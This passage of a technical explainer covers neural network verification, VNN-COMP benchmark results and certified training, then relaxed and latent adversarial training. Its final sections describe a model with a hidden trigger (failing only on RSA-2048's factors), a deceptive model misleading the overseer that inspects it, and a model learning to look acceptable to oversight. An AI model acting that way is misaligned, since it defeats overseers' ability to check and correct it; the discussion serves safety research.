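In their own work, Chiu and colleagues try to get some of this tightness with about as much computation as bound propagation takes. They consider changes that stay within a fixed straight-line distance of the original input, so X is a ball. Enclosing a ball in a box is wasteful, because in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the factor is about 55. They instead keep a closer-fitting shape at each layer and derive their lines from semidefinite constraints. On five image classifiers that had been hard to verify, this raised the share of images they could certify by 17% to 57.5%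 over the best earlier methods.

Since each method gives a true upper bound, a verifier can also run several and keep the lowest. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, ran a fast linear relaxation first, then a slower semidefinite one only on the images the first could not certify. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the semidefinite method alone certified 22% of images in 156 minutes, while the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. An attack showed that at most 48% could be certified. In theory the semidefinite method, which is tighter, should have matched the combination, but its solver failed to converge on some images.

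### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, usually by the sign of an unstable ReLU's input. The cases together cover X, so the largest of their upper bounds is a certified upper bound over all of X.

Splitting the example on z₁ gives these two cases:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and f = h₂, which is at most 2. This case is safe.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The triangle still allows h₂ to be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, so f ≤ (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

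The bound on the worse half is no better than before the split. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the relaxation allows h₂ = 1, although the true value of h₂ is 0. Splitting this half again on z₂ removes the error. If z₂ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + x₂, and if z₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2x₁. Neither exceeds 2. The proof has three leaves, each with a bound of 2, while checking every combination of signs would take four cases. On large networks, nearly all the savings come from stopping early like this, before every sign is fixed.

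A verifier can split the input range instead. For instance, treating positive and negative x₂ separately lowers the triangle bound from 3 to about 2.67 on each half, so the proof would need further splits. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because the number of pieces grows quickly with each extra input dimension.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early complete verifier that delays splitting as long as possible. As *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes it, the verifier keeps a trial value for every variable and corrects any that violate the linear constraints. It then corrects one violated ReLU at a time, which may violate the linear constraints again. If the trial values eventually satisfy every constraint, they are a real counterexample. If the corrections don't settle a ReLU, the verifier splits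 on it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that this can still lead to exponentially many cases.

### Why no known method is always fast

The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that could quickly decide whether any given ReLU network has a counterexample could also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Salman and colleagues cite NP-completeness as the reason exact verifiers struggle with large networks.

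Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-hard because 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, can be reduced to it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Inputs can also fall between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to detect these, built from x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. If a counterexample is an input that makes all of these expressions 0, the network has one exactly when the formula has a solution.

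The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes a test set of this sort. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them within the limit of roughly 100 seconds per formula, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases as problems grow, and many individual cases are much easier.

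Reluplex's own test case has become easy too. It was a set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, though faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

### The barrier for one neuron at a time

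In the example, bound propagation and the exact linear program both gave 3, so a better solver would not have helped. Salman and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains a ReLU's graph between l and u. A method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex set therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program with a triangle around every unstable ReLU and the tightest l and u that the same approach can supply.

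The barrier also applies to the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues, which seems at first to avoid it because it keeps the true ReLUs, without triangles. For the example, let z₁ and z₂ range freely from −2 to 2 and put a price of ½ on each departure from the wiring:

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂ − z₁) + ½(x₁ − x₂ − z₂)

ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, which is at most 1, and the x terms add up to x₁. The maximum is again 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and no other multipliers give a smaller upper bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same best bound for ReLUs and most other common activation functions.

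To find out how much this matters in practice, they computed the best possible bound for a range of trained networks. This meant solving two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for l and one for u, and took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a gradient attack, a fast dual method close to CROWN, and an exact solver that treats the sign of each ReLU's input as a yes-or-no variable. The exact solver had an hour per problem and gave only a range when it ran out of time, which happened often.

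The table shows some of their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and δ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Each figure is a percentage of the test images.

| How the network was trained | δ | Attack finds a failure | True share of failures, from the exact solver | Best linear program cannot rule out failure | Fast dual method cannot rule out failure |
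|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| To minimise a relaxed bound | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

For the network trained on attacked images, the fast method's upper bound on the share of images that can fail is about 55 percentage points above the attack's lower bound, and the best linear program narrows this gap by only about 10 points. The exact solver proved that at most 34.4% of the images can fail, so at least 27 points of the remaining gap are due to slack in the relaxation. The gap nearly disappears for the network in the last row, which was trained on a relaxed bound (certified training).

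Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest δ they could certify for individual images. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest δ at which the attack succeeded was between 1.5 and 5 times the largest certified δ. These figures come from only ten images. A stronger attack might also have succeeded at a smaller δ, so the relaxation may not account for the whole difference.

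### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier comes from relaxing each neuron separately, not from convexity. The smallest convex set around all the real records would give the exact answer, because a linear score has the same maximum over that set as over the records. But describing that set for a whole network can take an enormous number of inequalities. Multi-neuron relaxations add some of those inequalities.

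A single extra inequality is enough for the example:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1

The right-hand side equals x₁ + 1. The left-hand side is 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and none of these exceeds x₁ + 1 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. The inequality is therefore sound, and it lowers the bound to 2, the true maximum. Adding the two triangles' top edges gives the same inequality with a constant of 2 instead of 1. The improvement is possible because |z₁| + |z₂| is never more than 2, so the pairs (z₁, z₂) that can occur fill only half of the square that the two separate intervals allow.

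Finding such inequalities takes a lot of computation. A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of signs, and a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute joint inequalities for only a small number of neurons. They choose these neurons with the rules that branch and bound already uses to decide where to split, since those rules are meant to find neurons whose triangles loosen the bound.

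The method was added to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested on fully connected digit classifiers. With it, Marabou solved 49% more problems and took 17% less time than without it. The method was compared only with other bound-tightening methods in Marabou, so these figures don't show how it would perform against the fastest verifiers.

### What verifiers can prove at present

VNN-COMP gives the best public picture of the state of the art. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks in 2025. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

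The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound and adds further inequalities to tighten the bounds. It solved 3,164 of the problems, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs of safety and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
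| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Road signs, two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

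The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because their softmax and attention steps are difficult to bound. No tool proved any of the road-sign problems safe.

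α,β-CROWN checked the sentence classifiers on boxes around sentence embeddings, like those in *NLP Verification*. In 61% of the boxes, it found a point that the classifier gets wrong, though such a point might not correspond to any sentence.

These percentages don't estimate how often verification would succeed on ordinary inputs. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers made the test harder by removing images that plain CROWN could certify. Another benchmark consists of 60 problems chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them. The full set of 60,000 problems they came from gives a fairer impression. It uses six networks that researchers had trained to be easy to certify, and α,β-CROWN left 5% of the problems unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

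One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without branching. It proved 544 problems safe, a little over a quarter of the winner's total, though it also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so the rules give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for an incorrect one. The penalty applies only when somebody can show that an answer is wrong. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer problems as safe, far more than any other tool. But the benchmark's designers had removed every problem for which their attack found a counterexample, so ACT's perfect score is no evidence that its proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues warn that, because of this filtering, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

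A benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples is a better check. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. Vibecheck, which came second overall, received none anywhere in the regular track, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. The organisers eventually want to require a proof with every "safe" verdict, which would reduce the need to trust the tool.

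### Proofs in exact and rounded arithmetic

Every bound so far has assumed exact real numbers, but computers round. Suppose the specification for the example were that f never exceeds 2, and the deployed machine kept three significant digits. Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.006. Then h₁ is 1.006, which the machine rounds to 1.01, and h₂ is 0.994. If the machine computes the failure score as (h₁ − 2) + h₂, it gets −0.99 + 0.994 = 0.004. The score is positive, so the deployed network violates a specification that holds in exact arithmetic. With the original limit of 2.5, the same rounding would not cause a violation, because the true maximum is 0.5 below the limit.

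Real machines keep many more digits, so a modest margin is probably enough for most networks. But Szász and colleagues built malicious networks for which it is not enough.

Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations and could push a computed U slightly below the true bound. The standard remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers say that its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Even then, the proof has to allow for rounding in the deployed network.

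Rounding has also caused problems for the competition's judges. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could correctly prove a network safe while another received credit for a "counterexample" that met the specification only within the tolerance. Since 2026, the input has to lie strictly within X, and the judges run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that reported the network safe. The judges' software also rounds, so a case very close to the boundary could still be judged differently on another machine.

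## Training a network so that its bounds are tight enough to use

Salman and colleagues found a much smaller gap between attack and proof for a network trained on a relaxed bound than for one trained on attacked images. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, found a more extreme contrast between two other digit classifiers. At a radius of 0.1, an attack caused errors on 9% of images for a network trained on attacked images, and the linear program certified none. For a network trained on the linear program's bound, the attack caused errors on 18% of images, but the linear program certified 78%.

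Ordinary training lowers the loss on particular images and does nothing to keep the bounds tight. The width of a unit's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If a unit has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, its interval is ten times as wide as theirs. Even if each ReLU then halves the width, five such layers make the intervals about 3,000 times as wide. The linear program also gives loose bounds, though the problem is milder. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for n inputs, n hidden units and random weights of 1 or −1, its bound on the sum of the hidden units is at least n²/2, while the semidefinite bound grows only as fast as n^1.5.

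The gap depends on the weights, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different gaps. Certified training looks for weights that make the gap small. In the first toy network, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x) always add up to 1, but the interval bound on their sum is 2. Replacing both units with ReLU(0.5) keeps the sum at 1 for every x and lowers the interval bound to exactly 1.

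### The certified loss

Let bᵢ be the score of wrong label i minus the score of the right label. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is log(1 + Σ exp(bᵢ)). It is close to zero when every bᵢ is very negative. Adversarial training computes this loss on an image that a gradient attack has changed. Certified training replaces each bᵢ with a certified upper bound Uᵢ. Because the loss rises with every bᵢ, the three quantities stand in a fixed order:

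loss on the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss over X ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(Uᵢ))

Certified training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of the right-hand side over the training images. It can do this by making the network more robust or by narrowing the gap between the right-hand side and the true worst case. The right-hand side is never below the true worst case, so a low value for an image guarantees that the true worst case for that image is also low. The left-hand side gives no such guarantee, because it also falls when the network becomes harder for the attack to search without becoming more robust.

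### Wong and Kolter's dual network

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published an early method of this kind. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, explains it for a network with one hidden layer. For an image x, a radius δ and one wrong label, the steps are as follows:

1. Find bounds l and u on the input to each hidden unit. These are its value at x, minus or plus δ times the sum of the sizes of its weights.
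2. Take the weight of each hidden unit in the failure score and multiply it by a slope. The slope is 1 if the ReLU is always on, 0 if it is always off and u/(u − l) if it is unstable. Call the result gⱼ.
3. Pass the gⱼ back through the first layer's weights to get a coefficient pᵢ for each pixel.
4. Compute the bound, where the third sum runs over the unstable units only:

U = Σ pᵢxᵢ + δ Σ |pᵢ| + Σ max(gⱼ, 0)(−lⱼ) + constants

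5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other wrong label, put the results into the loss, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.

This again gives a bound of 3 on f in the two-input example from the previous section. Steps 2 and 3 are almost the same as backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. Wong and Kolter call these steps the dual network because they produce a feasible point of the linear program's dual. Wong and Kolter fix the slope at u/(u − l) instead of searching for a better one, so the bound is looser than the linear program's, but it is fast enough to recompute at every training step.

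The second sum in the formula penalises sensitivity to the pixels, and the third penalises unstable ReLUs, especially those with a very negative l. Training on U therefore favours smaller weights and ReLUs that stay on or off throughout X.

Locus Lab demonstrates this with 12 points in a plane, each surrounded by a small square that the classifier should label uniformly. After ordinary training, the full linear program certified 8 of the 12 squares. Three of the other four contained real failures, and the last was safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it. After training on the looser dual bound, all 12 squares were certifiable and the network still classified every point correctly.

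### Interval training

Interval bounds take even less computation, but for a deep network with random initial weights they are so wide that training on them directly tends to fail. Interval training starts with a tiny radius and gradually increases it, because at a radius of zero every interval is a single point and the bound is exact.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original method. It minimises

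κ × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss)

and lowers κ from 1 to 0 while the radius grows. The growth phase originally took hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. Later researchers shortened it by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from exploding. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used a typical modern schedule for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. It has 160 epochs in total, with one on clean images and 80 in which the radius grows.

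Kaulen and colleagues found that many later studies were wrong to drop the gradual shift from clean to certified loss as unnecessary. When they restored the shift and retuned the other settings, the older methods did considerably better than their published results.

### The price in accuracy

An ordinary image classifier can label about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but Locus Lab shows that a gradient attack at 8/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training recovers much of the accuracy lost to such attacks but somewhat lowers accuracy on unchanged images, called clean accuracy. Certified training lowers clean accuracy further.

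The table compares recent results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, and De Palma introduced CC-Dist. Both methods mix attacks with bounds. SortNet is an older network with a special architecture. All figures are percentages of test images, and a dash means the source has no figure.

| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Proved correct |
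|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training (De Palma) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | SABR, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 82.0 | – | 64.1 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training (De Palma) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | SABR, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 56.1 | – | 34.3 |
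| 8/255 | AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | SortNet (Melis and colleagues) | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |

The last column gives the share of images for which a verifier proved that every image within the radius gets the right label. The column before it gives the share that survived AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and a stronger attack could lower those figures. For the adversarially trained networks, De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 images, for up to ten minutes each. Their low scores reflect proofs the verifier could not finish and don't show that the networks fail. These networks also use the same fairly small seven-layer design as CC-Dist and AD-CERT, and larger adversarially trained networks do better under attack.

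At 2/255, certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 6 to 9 points compared with adversarial training. At 8/255, the drop is more than 20 points, and the certified networks mislabel almost half of the unchanged images. Loose bounds are no longer the main problem at this radius. For AD-CERT, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by less than a point, so even a perfect verifier could hardly raise the network's certified accuracy.

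SortNet gets the best certified accuracy at 8/255 without relaxing any ReLUs. Its architecture guarantees that if no pixel changes by more than δ, no score does either. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by at most 2δ, so any answer that leads by more than that is safe. At 2/255, though, SortNet certifies only 56.9% of images, well below the other methods.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Their retuned version of plain interval training certifies 35.4% of images at 8/255, within half a percentage point of AD-CERT. They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images, which De Palma followed. When they tuned on separate images, results on the test images were worse. Tuning on the test images doesn't invalidate the individual proofs, but the resulting percentages are probably higher than they would be on new images.

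Scores are lower on harder image sets. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and a radius of only 1/255, CC-Dist labels 28.2% of images correctly and certifies 14.0%. An adversarially trained network of the same design labels 40.3% correctly.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with loose interval bounds often produces networks with higher certified accuracy than tighter bounds do, even though a tighter bound should give a more accurate training signal. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five bounds on a small digit classifier at a radius of 0.3, using the same bound for training and certification. They measured each bound's tightness by how many images it could certify on a separate, ordinarily trained network as the radius grew.

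| Bound | Tightness | Jumps as weights change | Sensitive to weights | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% |
| Intervals for unstable ReLUs only (hBox) | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the output, intervals before it | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% |

Tightness itself cannot explain the worse results. For any given weights, a strictly tighter bound certifies at least as many images as intervals do, so the best weights for the tighter bound must certify at least as many as the best weights for intervals. Gradient descent evidently fails to find those weights when it trains with the tighter bound. Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons.

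One problem is that some bounds jump as the weights change. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a network has an input x between −1 and 1, a single weight w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, using the flat line at zero when w is at most 0 and the sloping line x + w when w is above 0. The lower bound on the output is therefore 1 up to w = 0, then drops to just above 0. The gradient is zero to the left of the drop, so gradient descent cannot detect the drop from there.

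The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. In Wong and Kolter's bound, the numerator and denominator of the slope u/(u − l) both depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add such slopes. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, the bound can in the worst case be a ratio of polynomials of degree 18 million. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

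The table fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the bounds also differ in other ways. A more controlled experiment widened every interval by 1.5 on each side before each ReLU, which gave 77.3% certified accuracy. The researchers then varied the widening between 0 and 1.5, so that it jumped very often as the bounds changed. These intervals were never looser than those with constant widening, but certified accuracy fell to 11.3%, about what a network would get by always giving the same answer. With far fewer jumps, it was 79.6%, slightly better than with constant widening. So tightness does help, as long as the bound doesn't jump too often.

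Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds directly. Removing the jumps, for instance, often made a bound looser, and none of the repaired versions beat plain intervals.

Other researchers have worked around the problem. CROWN-IBP starts with CROWN bounds on the output and shifts to interval bounds as the radius grows. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned it, it certified 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals alone. De Palma also points to Gaussian loss smoothing, which averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the one-weight example, when the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged bound falls from 0.98 at w = −0.2 to 0.85 at w = −0.1, so the gradient now reflects the drop before w reaches it.

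### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most of the best recent methods combine attacks with bounds during training. SABR, published in 2023, first runs a gradient attack to find an image within the allowed radius that gives a high loss. It then draws a much smaller box around that image, still within the allowed radius, and computes interval bounds for the small box only. The intervals stay narrow, so training doesn't have to restrict the network as much.

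The resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, because the small box leaves out most of X. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the full set after training, using sound bounds and branch and bound. An unsound training method can still waste effort or produce a network that is hard to certify.

MTL-IBP is simpler. It minimises

(1 − α) × (loss on the attacked image) + α × (certified loss)

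Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. De Palma used an α of 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. A weight this small can still matter because the certified loss may be very large. For example, with one wrong label, b = −3 under attack and U = 12, the weighted adversarial and certified terms each contribute about 0.048. With α = 0.004, MTL-IBP certified 63.2% of images at 2/255, compared with 1.2% for De Palma's adversarially trained network, though their training schedules also differed.

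As Melis and colleagues reduced this weight in AD-CERT, clean accuracy and survival under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

TAPS splits the network, rather than the loss, into two parts. It computes intervals for the first part to get a box containing every internal state that an image in X can produce. A gradient attack then searches the box for the state that gives the worst output from the second part. The box overestimates the worst case and the attack may underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. Latent adversarial training also attacks internal states, but usually without computing a box that contains all the reachable ones.

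Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) argue in *CTBENCH* that earlier comparisons of such methods were unfair because researchers used different schedules and verifiers and often tuned their settings poorly. They built a common library and retuned the methods systematically. In the CTBENCH results that Melis and colleagues reproduce, mixing attacks into training helps a great deal at a radius of 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255. At 2/255, the certified share of CIFAR-10 images is 56.0% for interval training alone, 63.6% for SABR, 64.2% for the better of TAPS and a variant, and 64.4% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, all of them fall between 35.2% and 35.5%.

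Kaulen and colleagues retuned several of these methods again to find the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best setting. At 2/255, SABR had the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, though only by a small margin.

AD-CERT and CC-Dist add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is itself almost impossible to certify. AD-CERT trains the new network on attacked images to match the probabilities the teacher gives for the clean ones, while a second loss term lowers the interval bound. CC-Dist matches the teacher's internal activations instead. With both methods, the new network gains some of the teacher's accuracy and remains certifiable.

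### Making an easy property verifiable

In 2018, Christiano argued that verification might be feasible if developers could train the model to be easier to verify and only wanted to certify an easy property that the model satisfies with some margin. The image results support the claim that training can help. Without any change to the architecture, training raised the share of CIFAR-10 images on which the network is provably robust to perturbations of size 2/255 from about 1% to 64%.

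They also suggest that slack matters. Melis and colleagues report results for an adversarially trained teacher and an AD-CERT network in five settings. The share of the teacher's correct answers that survive attack is a rough measure of slack.

| Images and radius | Teacher's correct answers that survive attack | Share of clean accuracy lost by the certified network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
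| Digits, 0.3 | 94.4% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.7% | 10.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 70.9% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.1% | 27.0% |

The penalty for requiring proofs was almost zero when the teacher was already robust on nearly every image, and it rose steadily as the property became harder to satisfy. We would expect this pattern from Christiano's argument, but it may not hold elsewhere because the experiments covered only five settings and one architecture.

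A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust and trivial to certify, so the difficulty is making a network accurate as well. Christiano's hope depends on whether a useful model has an equally useful, certifiable model nearby. Such models may be common in principle. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But no known training method produces such a model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without a large loss of accuracy.

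A rule against breaking into strangers' computers might leave more slack, because most useful work never comes close to violating it. Security testing does come close, so it would probably have less slack. Certified training would also need a formula for the failure score, and there isn't one yet.

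## Searching internal states with a gradient-based adversary

Ordinary adversarial training needs only examples of failure, while certified training needs a formula for the failure score. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a story-writing system highly reliable by adversarially training a classifier to detect text that describes people being injured. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable even to the method that had generated their training attacks.

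Some inputs that make a model fail are too hard for any adversary to find. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes from a public factoring challenge. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce them. Nobody had factored it when Evan Hubinger discussed the example in 2019. If someone publishes the factors after deployment, the model will eventually receive them as input and fail.

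Hubinger's essay, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives other conditions that are easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a model might fail only when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The adversary then couldn't even show that a failing input exists.

### Describing a failure without producing it

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a failing input without constructing it. Such a description is called a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. He wanted it to remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and he wanted the adversary to be able to find a failing one easily if any existed. Descriptions of the form "An input that contains X" are suitable, but "A distribution over inputs that would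 make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could behave acceptably on it.

"Acceptable" is a weak requirement here, since honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting both count. The hope is that always behaving acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder.

Hubinger turns this into a training procedure with an overseer, a person who answers questions with the model's help. The basic version has three steps:

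1. Ask the overseer for a pseudo-input on which the model is particularly likely to do something unacceptable.
2. Ask the overseer whether the model is in fact unacceptable on that pseudo-input.
3. If the answer is yes, penalise the model in training.

This version depends on keeping unfair descriptions out. It also treats a situation that will probably never arise like one that arises every day. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no penalty with an estimate of how often the model will fail in deployment. If F means that the model behaves unacceptably and A is a condition that an input may satisfy, the estimate is

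P(F) ≈ the largest value, over all permitted A, of P(A) × P(F given A)

An unfair description now does little harm. If the situation it describes almost never occurs, P(A) is tiny, and so is the product.

The formula errs on the unsafe side, though. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A) × P(F given A) = P(A and F) ≤ P(F)

No product can exceed the true failure probability, so the largest product is a lower bound. Suppose a model fails in 100 non-overlapping situations, each occurring once in a million inputs. The true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, but the product for any one situation is 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low. Adding the products for separate situations would help, but the sum would still omit any situation that the adversary didn't find.

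The formula is exact only if some permitted condition covers all the failures, except any with zero probability. The condition may also cover harmless inputs. The essay says it must match the failures exactly, but a reader points out in a comment that "any input" also works. P(A) is then 1 and the second factor is the failure probability itself, so the overseer is left with the original problem. A narrower condition is useful only if it makes the chance of failure easier to judge.

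In verification, a relaxed maximum is at or above the true worst case, but Hubinger's maximum is at or below the true failure probability, even if the overseer knows every probability exactly. In practice the overseer has to estimate these probabilities, and the estimates could be too high or too low.

### What the overseer would have to know

The overseer can't test the model on the factors of RSA-2048 either, so it has to work out P(F given A) without an example. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible because a condition can only matter if the model can check for it, and an overseer that can use the model should know about any condition the model can check for.

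He lists four requirements, for some small probability ε:

- If the overseer thinks the probability of failure is below ε, it really is below ε.
- If a model's failure probability is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Some good model exists that is not too hard to find, and the overseer can be confident that its failure probability is below ε.

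The first requirement is the counterpart of soundness. The fourth, which Hubinger considers the most critical, is like certified training in that it calls for a model that is both good and checkable. An overseer that is uncertain by default can easily refuse to approve a bad model, but it must understand a good model in detail before approving it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on better tools for seeing what a model does internally.

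The method also depends on an overseer that gets help from the model it is inspecting. If that model is deceptive, its help could be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that people already trust, and checking often enough that no new version learns to fool the old one between checks.

A commenter objected that training against the overseer's verdict might teach the model to look acceptable without actually being acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped the overseer would only need to work before the model became deceptive, leaving only the problem of ordinary overfitting to an imperfect signal.

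*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the idea more briefly as training a model both to imitate the overseer and to reduce the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Gradient descent would adjust the model's weights and perhaps train the adversary. But the search for failures would consist of questions and answers in words, without following a gradient through the model's internal states.

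### Changing activations instead

*Latent Adversarial Training*, an essay from June 2022, proposed a simpler adversary called the Surgeon. The Surgeon changes the activations of the model being trained, for example by adding 5 to one neuron, and looks for changes that make the model behave badly. The developer then trains the model to behave well despite them.

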